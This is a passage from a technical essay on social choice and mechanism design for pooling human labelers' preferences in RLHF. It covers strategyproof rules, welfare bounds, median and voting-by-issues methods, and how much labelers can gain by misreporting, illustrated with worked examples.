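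*Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) comes close to the labeling case because it allows any finite set of strategies instead of requiring rankings. A labeler who judges n pairs has 2ⁿ possible sets of answers, so this condition is met. But Gibbard's result also requires one of those sets to be best whatever the other labelers do, whereas in Kleine Buening and colleagues' model, labelers choose a parameter θ and leave the individual answers to chance.

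### A direct argument for 1/k

Because the linear model does not fix the scale of θ, the 1/k ceiling has a short proof that covers every method, deterministic or randomized. Suppose there are ten labelers and ten outputs. Each labeler values a different output at 0.001 and the other nine at zero. The outputs' probabilities of being chosen add up to 1, so at least one labeler, say Eva, has her output chosen with probability at most 1/10.

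Now suppose Eva values her output at 1 instead, and nobody else changes. The chance that her output is chosen must stay the same, at 1/10 or less. If reporting 1 raised that chance, she would gain by reporting 1 when her true value was 0.001. If it lowered the chance, she would gain by reporting 0.001 when her true value was 1. Her output is now worth 1 in total and every other output only 0.001, so the method achieves at most about 10.1% of the best welfare. As the 0.001 shrinks toward 0, this bound approaches 1/10, and the same argument with k labelers gives 1/k.

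Eva wants only one thing, so she can't show how strongly she wants it by giving up something else. Any method that stops a mildly interested labeler from exaggerating must also ignore the strength of a labeler's preference when she really does care a thousand times more.

The argument compares only the average chances that follow from each report, so noise doesn't affect it. The size of the loss does depend on how strong a preference the developer allows. If Eva's reward can't exceed 1, average reward falls short by only 0.09. The loss reaches the 0.9 of Theorem 3.5 if her reward can be 10, or k in general. So the ratio in Corollary 3.6 holds for all lotteries, while the full additive loss requires either a high cap on θ or Hylland's condition.

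### How good can a strategyproof rule be?

If no reward is negative, a lottery with equal odds reaches the ceiling. Draw a labeler i with probability 1/k and deploy π_i, the policy that labeler i likes best. Then

E[W] = (W(π_1) + … + W(π_k)) / k

≥ (J_1(π_1) + … + J_k(π_k)) / k²

≥ (J_1(π*) + … + J_k(π*)) / k² = W(π*) / k.

The second line includes only the drawn labeler's own reward, which gives a lower bound when the others' rewards can't be negative. The third line holds because no labeler likes π* better than their own favorite. If labelers report θ directly, honesty is optimal because a report matters only when its author is drawn. So 1/k is the best possible guarantee when there are at least as many outputs as labelers. A fixed dictator gives no guarantee, because the dictator may be someone who barely cares about the outcome.

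When there are fewer outputs than labelers, a developer can get a better guarantee by ignoring the labels and choosing an output at random. With m outputs and non-negative rewards, this achieves on average at least 1/m of the best welfare. Eva's argument, applied to a case where every output is some labeler's favorite, shows that no strategyproof method can guarantee more. With four possible outputs and a thousand labelers, the best guarantee is a quarter rather than a thousandth. A chatbot has far more possible outputs than labelers, so its limit is 1/k, where k is the number of labelers.

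Earlier research fixed the scale of each person's preferences, which rules out Eva's example. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen scale every voter's utilities from 0 for the worst output to 1 for the best. With two outputs, majority vote then maximizes welfare and is strategyproof. With more than two outputs and many voters, the welfare a strategyproof rule can guarantee depends on the number of outputs m and hardly at all on the number of voters.

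*Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* (Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen, 2014) proposes a simple rule for choosing among m outputs. With probability ¾ the rule picks any output at random, and with probability ¼ it draws a random voter and picks at random among that voter's √m favorites, rounded down. It achieves at least 0.37/m^(3/4) of the maximum welfare. The paper also proves that no strategyproof rule based on rankings alone can guarantee more than a constant multiple of 1/m^(2/3). Lee (2019), in *Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes*, matched that bound up to a constant factor with a rule that mixes random dictatorship with a random choice from one voter's m^(1/3) favorites.

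Such rules do badly when a sizable minority likes a compromise output almost as much as its favorites. Suppose there are 1,001 outputs. One hundred voters each have ten private favorites worth nearly 1 and value the remaining output, z, just below them. Another 1,000 voters each like a different one of the other outputs and rank z last. Output z is worth about 100 in total and every other output about 2. A unilateral rule draws one of z's hundred supporters 9% of the time and then picks z with probability at most 1 in 11. It therefore picks z less than 1% of the time overall and achieves about 3% of the best welfare.

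For three outputs the guarantees are much better. With many voters, the best rule based on rankings guarantees between 61.6% and 64.1% of the highest possible welfare, and a rule that also uses the numbers guarantees more than 66%. The second rule relies partly on a lottery by Feige and Tennenholtz that draws one voter and sets the odds by how much that voter values their second choice. If the second choice is worthless to the voter, the odds for first, second and third are 4 : 1 : 1. If it is as good as the first, they are 3 : 3 : 0. Overstating the second choice's value raises its chance but lowers the favorite's, and the formula balances the two so that the voter does best by telling the truth. A developer can therefore get honest reports of how strongly one person feels about one output relative to another, but Eva's example concerns how strongly she feels compared with other people.

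Even with a fixed scale and numerical reports, no strategyproof rule can guarantee 94% of the best welfare. The proof needs only three voters:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2.3 | 2 | 1 |

To reach 94% of the best total, 2.3, a rule must pick the compromise A at least 54% of the time, which leaves voter 1 with at most 0.838. If voter 1 claims that A is worth almost nothing, B has the highest reported total. A rule that reaches 94% of this new best total must then pick B so often that voter 1 actually gets at least 0.88. Voter 1 therefore gains by lying, so the rule isn't strategyproof.

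The guarantee a strategyproof rule can offer also depends heavily on how success is measured. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen recount that Ariel Procaccia asked in 2010 how closely such a rule could approximate scores based on rankings, such as the Borda count. By that measure, a random choice that ignores people's rankings already achieves at least half of the best score, because the average output gets half of the maximum points. Low guarantees like 1/k appear when success is measured by how strongly people feel.

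### How much a worst case proves

In the first version of their abstract, Kleine Buening and colleagues wrote without qualification that, with k labelers, every strategyproof method does worse than the best policy by a factor of k. They added "in the worst case" in the published version, and a strategyproof method can do much better in other cases. Suppose 90 of 100 labelers value only x, the other ten value only y, and all feel equally strongly. A random dictatorship, which follows one labeler chosen at random, achieves an average reward of 0.82. That is 91% of the maximum of 0.9, although the method guarantees only 1% of the maximum in the worst case with 100 labelers.

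The theorem also compares strategyproof methods with a policy chosen by someone who knows everybody's true θ. A manipulable method finds that policy only if people are honest. When Dan lied to the welfare-maximizing method, it achieved about 1% of the best welfare, less than the 1/11 that a random dictatorship guarantees for the same eleven labelers. So the ceiling alone doesn't justify preferring a manipulable method.

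The proof also assumes that every output has its own feature, so labelers may hold any ranking. When outputs share features, many rankings are impossible. For example, if we add an output c with features halfway between those of Ann and Ben's outputs a and b, a linear reward for c is always the average of the rewards for a and b. Nobody can then rank c first, so the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply directly.

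Restricting the possible preferences is one way to escape the theorem. Brandt (2023), in *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains*, considers populations that always have a majority winner. If the number of voters is odd, choosing that winner is strategyproof and requires no dictator. But on any larger, sufficiently connected set of preferences, only random dictatorships are strategyproof and able to make any output certain. The majority winner can also have low welfare, as in the earlier population where a quarter of the people felt strongly about x, because rankings don't show how strongly people feel.

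A developer can also tolerate small gains from lying, but this alone helps little. Suppose rewards run up to 1 and a labeler may gain up to 0.001 by misreporting. If the ten labelers in Eva's example start with rewards of 0.033 instead of 0.001, reporting 1 can raise her chance by at most 0.001/0.033, or about 3 percentage points. The ceiling rises from 10% to only about 16%. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method combines a small tolerance with strong assumptions about which policies are available.

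Payments can directly account for how strongly people hold their preferences. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, each person pays an amount equal to the reward everyone else loses because of their report, and Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen note that this maximizes social welfare exactly. In Eva's example, the person whose output wins would pay 0.001, the most that anyone else could have gained. Eva would gladly pay that if she values her output at 1, but if she values it at 0.001, she gains nothing by exaggerating. But the mechanism requires that people's rewards be measurable in money.

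Finally, a developer can check some of the reports. In *Who to Trust for Truthfully Maximizing Welfare?*, Fotakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis (2015) describe a method that selects a few critical people, verifies what they said, and ignores any false reports. To achieve a share 1 − ε of the best welfare, it needs to check a number of people proportional to ln(m)/ε, however large the population is. They also prove that any truthful method that guarantees a constant share needs a number of checks that grows at least with the logarithm of m. Checking requires some way to find out whether a report is true, which is much harder when people report their tastes than when they report facts.

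## Which exactly strategyproof rules exist when preferences are linear?

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem assumes that people may rank the options in any order. If everyone's preferences instead follow a common pattern, a strategyproof rule can give many people a say, and the best-known example of such a rule takes a median.

### The median on one scale

Suppose five people must agree on how long a chatbot's answers should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. Their ideal lengths are 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9, so the mean is 5 and the median is 4. If the person at 7 reports 10 instead, the mean rises to 5.6, which is closer to what they want. The median stays at 4, because 7 and 10 are both above it. They could move the median only by reporting less than 4, and that would move it further from 7.

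The argument assumes that preferences are single-peaked: each person has an ideal point and likes an option less the further it lies from that point in either direction. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) credits Duncan Black with showing in 1948 that the median is then strategyproof and the majority winner. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, identified every strategyproof rule that asks people only for their ideal points, treats people alike, and never picks an option if everyone prefers another. Each such rule adds fixed ballots, one fewer than the number of people, and takes the median of all the ballots. With five people and four fixed ballots at 5, the answer length is 5 unless all five people want a shorter answer or all five want a longer one. A developer can therefore build in a default without giving anyone a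 reason to lie. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, proved versions of these results for scales on which only some points are available, as when a chatbot has just three length settings.

A series of yes-or-no votes leads to the same median. Three of the five people want a length of at least 4, and only two want more than 4, so majority votes at every cutoff settle on 4. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) connects this description to Moulin's fixed ballots and extends it to several dimensions for people whose preferences on each dimension don't depend on the others.

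The median can be manipulated when preferences have another shape, as *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) points out. If the person at 7 prefers 3 to 4, they can report 0, which makes the reports 0, 2, 3, 4 and 9 and moves the median from 4 to 3.

### Why many features cause trouble

For each feature, Kleine Buening and colleagues' method takes the median of the reward weights that labelers report. It then chooses the policy that scores best under these medians. But labelers care about the policy, not whether the median weights match their own, and a single policy determines the outcome on all the features together.

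Suppose a chatbot can give a detailed answer with features (1, 0) or a brief one with features (0, 1), and three labelers have these weights:

| | Detail | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Fay | 3 | 2 |
| Gus | 1 | 4 |
| Hana | 5 | 6 |
| Median | 3 | 4 |

The brief answer scores higher under the median weights. If Fay reports (10, 2), the median weight on detail rises to 5, past her own value of 3, and the detailed answer wins. Her reward rises from 2 to 3, while the labelers' total reward falls from 12 to 9. On the length scale, pushing the median past her ideal point could only have hurt her, but here it gets her the answer she prefers.

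### Setting each feature independently

Kleine Buening and colleagues rule out such cases with an assumption about the available policies. Each policy produces a list z of average feature values across all situations, and they assume that the possible lists form a hyperrectangle, which is a box in any number of dimensions. A policy can then set each feature's average anywhere between its lowest and highest possible values, whatever it does with the other features.

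If each feature can range from −1 to 1 and a labeler's utility over d features is θ_1·z_1 + … + θ_d·z_d, the best policy for any θ sets a feature to 1 if its weight is positive and to −1 if its weight is negative, regardless of the weight's size. When the number of labelers is odd, the median weight has the sign that most of them reported, so the median rule amounts to a majority vote on each feature.

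To prove that honesty is optimal, we assume for now that labelers report θ directly, without noise. We hold everyone else's reports fixed and consider a feature to which one labeler truly gives a positive weight.

- If the median weight is positive when the labeler is honest, the policy already sets the feature to 1. This is the labeler's favorite value, so no lie can improve it (Lemma A.4).
- If the median is negative, more than half of the labelers reported negative weights, and all of them are other people. The median stays negative whatever this labeler reports (Lemma A.3).

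The same reasoning applies to negative weights. Since utility is a sum over features and the policy can set each feature separately, an honest report is best for all the features together. In Fay's example, both median weights are positive, but no answer can have the highest value of both features, so the step based on Lemma A.4 fails.

The proof also works only if the median is one of the reported weights. With an even number of labelers, the median is usually the average of the two middle values, so labelers can again gain by exaggerating. If two labelers report 1 and −2, the average is −0.5, and the first can turn it positive by reporting 3. To avoid this, a developer can use an odd number of labelers or decide in advance to take, say, the lower of the two middle values.

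The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply to the box because the rankings people can have are limited. With two features, the box has four corners, which people could rank in 24 ways without ties. Linear rewards allow only 8 of these, and in all 8, whether a person wants more of one feature doesn't depend on how the policy sets the other.

### When the assumption fails

Detail and brevity trade off, so their possible averages form a line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) instead of a box. The box assumption also fails in Ann and Ben's example, where the chatbot can mix output a, with features (½, ½), and output b, with features (¾, 0), but can't raise directness without lowering caution. With 20 features, a box would require a different policy for each of more than a million combinations of high and low values. The assumption is more plausible when each feature matters in different situations,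 for example if directness varies only in medical answers and humor only in casual conversation.

Another problem arises when a person's preference about one feature depends on another. Suppose Fay likes jokes in short answers but dislikes them in long ones, Gus wants long answers with jokes, and Hana wants long answers without jokes. Fay's favorite is a short answer with jokes. If all three vote for their favorites, long answers and jokes each win by two to one, and Fay gets the combination she dislikes. By voting against jokes, she gets long answers without them. A linear reward can still describe Fay's taste if it includes a feature for jokes in long answers. Adding such features makes the linear model more realistic, but the original features determine the new ones, so the possible averages no longer form a box.

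A better description of the choice can sometimes help. In the example with detail and brevity, a single feature, detail minus brevity, is enough, and the rule becomes a vote on the choice the chatbot actually faces. The labelers' weights on this feature are 1, −3 and −1, so the median is −1, the brief answer wins, and Fay can't change the result.

### Describing a model by its impact

Wojtowicz and colleagues build such votes into a general framework. They describe a system's work as a stream of queries, each consisting of a situation and two candidate outputs. For a query z, let α_z be the features of the first output minus those of the second, and let p_z be the probability that the system picks the first. The system's impact is the average, over the queries it will meet, of

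α_z · (p_z − ½).

Labeler i's expected reward, compared with tossing a coin on every query, is then θ_i·ψ, where ψ is the impact.

The feature difference between b and a is (¼, −½). The impact of a system that always picks b is half of this, (⅛, −¼). Compared with a coin toss, Ann, with θ = (1, 0), gains ⅛ and Ben, with θ = (0, 1), loses ¼. If two systems have the same impact, every labeler expects the same reward from both, even if the systems answer individual queries very differently.

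The possible impacts form a zonotope, which is the sum of one line segment per query, each in the direction of that query's α_z. With two features, two queries usually give a parallelogram and three usually give a hexagon. If every query varies only one feature, the zonotope is a box, so Kleine Buening and colleagues' assumption is a special case in this setting.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also assume that the model picks outputs by the Bradley-Terry formula, using its own reward parameter. They prove that every impact strictly inside the zonotope comes from exactly one such parameter, apart from differences that no query would reveal. A developer can therefore choose a desirable impact first and then find a model that has it.

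### Menus

Wojtowicz and colleagues adapt a general characterization of strategyproof rules to this framework from a 1990 paper by Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg. Everyone else's reports determine a labeler's menu of possible impacts, and the labeler's own report can't change it. A rule is strategyproof exactly when it always deploys the impact that each labeler likes best on their own menu.

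For example, if the other four people on the length scale report 2, 3, 4 and 9, the person at 7 can get any median from 3 to 4. Reporting honestly gets them 4, which they like best. Under the mean, the same person can get anything from 3.6 to 5.6. They would like 5.6 best, but reporting honestly gets them only 5, so the mean isn't strategyproof.

Designing menus that work for everyone at once is much harder, because the deployed impact has to be Ann's favorite on a menu that depends on Ben's report and also Ben's favorite on a menu that depends on Ann's. We can use the lemma to test any proposed rule, but not to find the rules.

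### Voting on each query

Voting by issues is one family of exactly strategyproof rules. Each query gets its own vote, and each labeler votes for the output their θ favors. A function f_z turns the votes into a number between −1 (always pick the second output) and 1 (always pick the first). An extra vote for an output must never make it less likely to be picked, and a unanimous vote must decide the query.

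Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that every such rule is strategyproof. Labeler i's expected reward, again compared with a coin toss, is half the average of f_z·(α_z·θ_i) over the queries. The labeler can't change the gap α_z·θ_i between the two outputs, so their vote affects this reward only through f_z. Voting for the output they prefer maximizes their contribution to each term, and reporting θ_i honestly casts all these votes at once. Exaggerating has no effect because only the sign of the reported gap counts.

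The features no longer need to be independent, because a system can settle each query separately even if the features trade off. But the votes may contradict each other. Suppose three queries are equally common. In one, the first output is more direct by one unit. In another, it is more cautious by one unit. In the remaining one, it is both. Three labelers with weights on directness and caution vote on whether to pick the first output:

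| Labeler's θ | More direct | More cautious | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −3) | Yes | No | No |
| (−3, 1) | No | Yes | No |
| (1, 1) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

No single θ gives the majority's answers, because anyone who wants more directness and also wants more caution must want the two together. The impact of these answers is one sixth of (1, 0) + (0, 1) − (1, 1), which is zero. So each labeler's expected reward is the same as if coin tosses had decided the answers, even though every answer matched the majority's.

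### A random dictatorship in one model

If f_z is a fixed weighted average of the votes, the rule gives everyone the same expected reward as a random dictatorship. If 70% of labelers prefer an output and all have equal weight, the system picks it 70% of the time. Everyone's expected reward is the same whether the developer draws one person to decide every query or a new person for each query. Labelers don't need to know the odds to see that honesty is optimal, as long as the odds don't depend on their reports.

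Carrying out the lottery literally would require a separate model for each labeler. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can usually replace it. The lottery's average impact lies in the zonotope, and unless it is on the boundary, exactly one parameter produces it.

Suppose detail is the only feature. On half the queries, one output is more detailed than the other by 1 unit, and on the rest by 3 units. If 70% of labelers like detail and the others dislike it, a random dictatorship picks the more detailed output 70% of the time on both kinds of query. Its impact is the average of 1 × 0.2 and 3 × 0.2, or 0.4. A single model with a weight of about 0.345 on detail has the same impact, but it picks the more detailed output 59% of the time when the difference is 1 unit and 74% when it is 3. Under either system, a labeler whose weight on detail is 2 expects 0.8 more utility than under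 coin tosses.

The single model therefore matches the lottery only on average over queries, and the match depends on knowing how often each kind of query will come up. If the large differences turn out to be rarer than expected, the two will no longer give people the same rewards. A single model also cannot exactly match an impact on the boundary. For example, if every labeler likes detail, the lottery always picks the more detailed output, and a single model can approach this only as its weight on detail grows without limit.

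### When pooled RLHF is strategyproof

Pooled RLHF is close to a random dictatorship. As in the Borda result, the fitted model's predictions match the labelers' choices on average, here with each query weighted by its feature difference. The same weighted average defines a model's impact. So the system has the same impact as a lottery that draws a labeler for each query and lets that person choose, noise included. This holds if the system meets the same mix of queries as the labelers did and picks outputs with the probabilities that the reward model predicts (Proposition 4).

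If labelers always pick the output they prefer, this lottery is voting by issues, so pooled RLHF is strategyproof (Corollary 1). If each labeler also has the same share of the labels on every query, the lottery is a random dictatorship.

When labels are noisy, labelers can gain by exaggerating. If Ann and Ben compare a and b equally often and both answer honestly, the system produces b 47% of the time. If Ann instead always picks b, this rises to 69%, and her expected reward increases from 0.617 to 0.672. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a labeler always gains by exaggerating further, so no report is optimal.

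But the gain is small in a large group, because a labeler can influence only their own share of the draws. On a query where their gap is g, a labeler who answers with honest noise loses g/(1 + e^g) times that share, compared with always picking the output they prefer. The factor g/(1 + e^g) is less than 0.28 for any g. With k labelers who provide equal shares of the labels, the method is ε-strategyproof with ε = 0.28/k, which is less than 0.0003 for a thousand labelers. This bound holds for any pattern of false answers, including those that no single θ would produce. If everyone exaggerates fully, the result is the random dictatorship.

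Wojtowicz and colleagues also bound how far honest but noisy labels can move the impact from that of the random dictatorship (Corollary 4). The distance is at most the average length of the queries' feature differences multiplied by the average of exp(−η·m) over labelers, where m is a labeler's smallest gap on any query and η measures how precisely people choose. If everyone's smallest gap is ¼, the second average is 0.78 at the ordinary precision of η = 1 and 0.007 at η = 20. The bound is weak when people are nearly indifferent on some query, because it depends on each labeler's smallest gap.

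### How this fits with the Borda result

In earlier examples, even labelers who answered without noise manipulated pooled RLHF by ranking a compromise below an output that nobody wanted. The results differ because they assume different ways of using the reward model. They also differ in whether they assume a labeler can fake only the direction of a preference or its consistency too.

| | Labelers can fake only which output they prefer | Labelers can also fake consistency |
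|---|---|---|
| The system samples one of two outputs | Honesty is optimal | Exaggeration pays, by at most 0.28/k |
| The system always produces the top-scoring output | Honesty is optimal with two outputs; with three or more, ranking a compromise last can pay | Exaggeration can change the winner even with two outputs |

In the earlier example with five people and three colors, a supporter of blue gained by ranking red last because the system always chose the highest-scoring color. Now suppose the system is instead given random pairs of colors and samples its choice from each pair. Each color's chance of being picked is its share of the 15 Borda points, so honest rankings give red 7/15, blue 6/15 and green 2/15. The same lie moves 1/15 of the probability from red to green and leaves blue's chance unchanged. This makes the liar worse off, because they prefer red to green.

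A chatbot usually samples from everything it could say rather than choosing between two given answers, and this is enough to make manipulation possible again. Suppose the system samples from all three colors at once, in proportion to exp(reward). With honest labels, the fitted rewards make it produce red 51% of the time, blue 38% and green 11%. If one supporter of blue falsely ranks red last, it produces red and blue 41% of the time each and green 18%. If this person values blue at 1, red at ¼ and green at 0, their expected reward rises from 0.506 to 0.515. The lie benefits any such supporter who values red at less than about a third of blue, even though the labels contain no noise.

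So Corollary 1 covers systems that choose between two options of the same kind that labelers compared. In ordinary RLHF, lowering the weight of the drift penalty makes the system concentrate more on its top-scoring output, which brings it closer to the conditions under which the Borda manipulation works.

### Is there a complete list of strategyproof rules?

Linear preferences are more restricted than those in Gibbard's theorem, so more rules are strategyproof. Lotteries over a finite list of outputs also allow more strategyproof rules when people report numbers. *Strategy-proof probabilistic rules for expected utility maximizers*, by Van der Stel, Bogomolnaia and Barberà, describes a large class of them. Wojtowicz and colleagues called finding a complete description an open problem in August, and as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have published one. Two papers from the autumn made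 progress on related problems.

In *Strategy-proof choice on strictly convex frontiers*, Chen and Wang (2026) study people with linear preferences who must choose a point on the surface of a rounded shape, such as a ball. They prove that any deterministic rule that is strategyproof and respects unanimous agreement must have a dictator. If the group may also choose points inside the shape, a fixed weighted average of everyone's favorite points is strategyproof, because a false report changes only the liar's own term and can't improve it for them. The expected outcome of a random dictatorship is also an average of this kind. The theorem doesn't apply to shapes with flat faces, such as a box or a zonotope. In a box, majority votes on each feature always lead to a corner, and nobody is a dictator.

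The other paper, *Truthful compromise and insurance on a sphere* (Chen and Wang, 2026), covers lotteries over points on a sphere, where a person's reward is higher the closer the chosen direction is to their ideal one. The rule must make honesty best for both risk-averse and risk-neutral people. It must also be efficient whenever people hold at most two different ideals, meaning that it never picks a point if another would be better for someone and worse for nobody. In four or more dimensions, the average outcome of any such rule must come from a vote on every direction. In each vote, the people whose ideals point toward one side form a camp, and the camp's strength is its chance of winning if everyone else united behind a single other ideal. This is voting by issues with one query for each direction, so the votes that Wojtowicz and colleagues showed to be strategyproof are the only possible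 source of average outcomes in this setting.

These rules can be better for everyone than a random dictatorship. Suppose three people have ideals at right angles to each other, so that each gets 1 from their own ideal and 0 from the others'. A random dictatorship gives each person an average of ⅓, while majority votes on every direction give each person exactly ½. The majority outcome isn't efficient, because a direction midway between the three ideals would give everyone 0.58. Chen and Wang prove that only random dictatorships remain if a rule must also be efficient when people hold three different ideals. In this example, requiring efficiency therefore lowers each person's average from ½ to ⅓.

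The sphere result doesn't settle the problem for labelers. People whose rewards are linear in the features are risk-neutral, so a rule has to make honesty best only for risk-neutral people. This weaker requirement may allow more rules. The impacts of a real system also form a zonotope, which has flat faces, unlike a sphere. Without a complete list of strategyproof rules, a developer can compare the known ones but can't tell whether an undiscovered one would serve the population better.

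## How does the pessimistic median make honesty nearly optimal with noisy comparisons?

The median rule is exactly strategyproof when labelers report θ directly and a policy can set each feature independently. Kleine Buening and colleagues designed their full method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, for noisy comparisons, but it still assumes that a policy can set each feature independently. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the θ that makes a labeler's answers most probable. Under this method, a labeler can gain a little by lying, but the possible gain shrinks as each labeler judges more pairs.

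### From answers to a policy

Suppose a chatbot can set its average directness and its average caution anywhere from −1 to 1. Iris, Joel and Kira each judge 200 pairs of outputs. In 100 of the pairs, one output is one unit more direct and both are equally cautious. In the other 100, one output is one unit more cautious and both are equally direct.

The algorithm first estimates each labeler's weights from that labeler's answers alone. Iris picks the more direct output 71 times out of 100, so her estimated weight on directness is the natural logarithm of 71/29, or 0.90.

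| | Picks the more direct output | Weight on directness | Picks the more cautious output | Weight on caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 71 of 100 | 0.90 | 53 of 100 | 0.12 |
| Joel | 62 of 100 | 0.49 | 33 of 100 | −0.71 |
| Kira | 35 of 100 | −0.62 | 69 of 100 | 0.80 |
| Median | | 0.49 | | 0.12 |

Next, the algorithm draws a confidence region around each estimate. The region contains every θ that implies nearly the same reward gaps as the estimate on the pairs the labeler judged. More exactly, the root-mean-square difference between the two sets of gaps must be at most f, which is a constant times

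√((d + log(k/δ)) / n).

Here d is the number of features, k the number of labelers, n the number of comparisons per labeler, and δ the probability that at least one region doesn't contain the θ its labeler reported. With δ at 5% and the constant set to 1, f is 0.17 in the example. Each feature varies in only half of the pairs, so each region is a circle of radius 0.25, larger than f.

The algorithm then considers every way of picking one point from each region and takes the coordinate-wise median of the three points each time. Joel has the middle weight on directness, so the median on that feature can range from 0.24 to 0.74. Iris has the middle weight on caution, so the median there can range from −0.13 to 0.37.

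Finally, the algorithm scores each policy by the lowest reward it would earn under any of these medians and chooses the policy with the highest score.

| Directness | Caution | Lowest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.24 − 0.13 = 0.11 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.24 − 0.37 = −0.13 |

The chatbot becomes as direct as possible but keeps caution at 0, because the median weight on caution could be positive or negative. Without the worst-case step, the algorithm would use the median estimate of 0.12 and raise caution to 1.

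The worst-case step deals with a problem that arises even with one honest labeler. An output that appears in a single comparison and wins it by luck can get the highest estimated reward, and more data about other outputs won't correct the mistake. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives an example with four outputs in which a policy that maximizes estimated reward falls short of the best reward by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the labeler makes. A pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

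Pessimism also makes the zero point of each feature matter. Comparisons show only differences between outputs, so a developer could equally measure caution from 0 to 2. The algorithm would still set caution to 0 when the sign is uncertain, but 0 would be the lowest possible value. Zhu and colleagues let the developer choose a reference point and suggest using the most common list of features in the data. Kleine Buening and colleagues' algorithm does not include a reference point.

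### Why overstating a preference can pay

Suppose Iris's true weight on caution is 0.12, as estimated. She wants caution set to 1, and can get this by picking the more cautious output 57 times instead of 53. Her estimated weight then rises to 0.28, and the possible medians range from 0.03 to 0.53. Since they are all positive, the algorithm raises caution to 1 and Iris gains 0.12.

Suppose Joel's and Kira's answers are fixed. If she answers honestly, she picks the more cautious output at least 57 times by chance about 24% of the time. About 3% of the time she picks it 43 times or fewer, and the algorithm lowers caution to −1. If she answers as though her weight were 1, she almost always reaches 57. This lie gains her about 0.09 on average over the randomness in her answers.

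The method is not exactly strategyproof. Noisy answers can give the estimate the wrong sign or make the region extend across zero, and claiming a larger weight makes both less likely.

Exaggerating can't do much more than this. Once Iris's region lies above zero on caution, claiming a weight of 30 instead of 1 changes nothing. If Joel and Kira both clearly disliked caution, nothing she claimed could raise it. Under the welfare-maximizing method, by contrast, Dan's exaggeration outweighed ten other people.

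The gain is also small because a region usually crosses zero only when the labeler's preference is weak. In this example, the average gain peaks at about 0.13, for a labeler whose true weight is about 0.25. With four times as many comparisons, both numbers halve. Exaggeration then helps mainly labelers with weaker preferences, who have less to gain.

### The bound on the gain

Theorem 4.1 generalizes this pattern. With probability at least 1 − δ, labeler i gains no more from a false θ than a constant times

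κ_i · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n).

The coverage coefficient κ_i measures how poorly the labeler's pairs cover the possible policies. If an estimate is off by 1 on a typical pair the labeler judged, κ_i is the largest error this could cause in the reward of any policy. In the example with Iris, κ is 2, so the bound is 0.35 with the constant set to 1. Her actual average gain was 0.09.

Suppose there are ten features, κ and the constant are both 1, and we ignore the logarithm.

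| Comparisons per labeler | Largest gain from lying |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 4,000 | 0.05 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 |

Halving the gain from misreporting takes four times as many comparisons from each labeler. Recruiting more labelers slightly raises the bound on this gain through its log(k) term.

A κ of 1 is optimistic for ten features. If each feature ranges from −1 to 1 and the options in each pair differ by one unit in only one feature, κ is 10 and the bound at 1,000 comparisons is 1 instead of 0.1. If the options in every pair differ by one unit in all ten features, in random directions, κ is about 3.2 and the bound is about 0.32.

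The constant can matter far more because it includes a factor of 2 + exp(R) + exp(−R), where R is the largest reward the developer considers possible. This factor is about 5 when R is 1 and about 150 when R is 5. With R at 5, the bound at 1,000 comparisons is about 15, although rewards between −5 and 5 can't differ by more than 10. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take more than 22 million comparisons per labeler.

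The factor is large because a labeler with a strong preference picks the same output almost every time, which makes the strength of the preference hard to estimate from the answers. Its direction is still clear, and the median depends mostly on direction, so the bound probably overstates the gain. But if a developer used the same constant to draw the confidence regions, nearly every feature would count as uncertain, and the policy would stay close to zero on those features.

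The theorem also doesn't quite match the definition of ε-strategyproofness, which averages over all runs, including the unlucky ones the theorem excludes. Adding δ times the most a labeler could gain to the bound covers those runs. Setting δ to 1/n keeps this extra term small and raises the original bound only through the logarithm.

### Why the data must cover every policy

In the proof of Theorem 4.1, Kleine Buening and colleagues hold everyone else's answers fixed and define the exact policy as the one the algorithm would choose if it knew labeler i's true θ exactly. They argue that no lie can get labeler i a better policy. A lie therefore gains at most what an honest labeler loses to noise. They bound this loss by the possible error in the exact policy's reward, which is at most 2f (the largest typical error on the labeler's own pairs) times the exact policy's coverage coefficient.

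Ordinary guarantees for pessimistic training need good coverage only of the best policy. Zhu and colleagues prove this for a single labeler in three steps:

1. The chosen policy's true reward is at least its worst-case score.
2. That score is at least as high as the best policy's score, since the algorithm chose the policy with the highest score.
3. The best policy's score is close to its true reward if the data cover that policy well.

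Data about other policies don't matter, because poor coverage only lowers a policy's score.

This reasoning doesn't apply to lying, because the exact policy depends on what the other labelers report. Strategyproofness requires honesty to be best whatever they report, so almost any policy could be the exact one. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore use the worst coverage across all policies, which they call uniform policy coverage.

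The bound on lying can be much looser than an ordinary guarantee. Suppose that in 99% of a labeler's pairs one output is more direct and more cautious by one unit, and in the other 1% one output is more direct but less cautious. The first kind of pair reveals the sum of the labeler's two weights, and only the second kind reveals the difference between them. The coverage coefficient is about 1 for a policy with high directness and high caution, but 10 for one with high directness and low caution. If the first policy is best for the population, an ordinary guarantee depends on the smaller coefficient, while the bound on lying depends on the larger one and needs 100 times as many comparisons to reach the same level.

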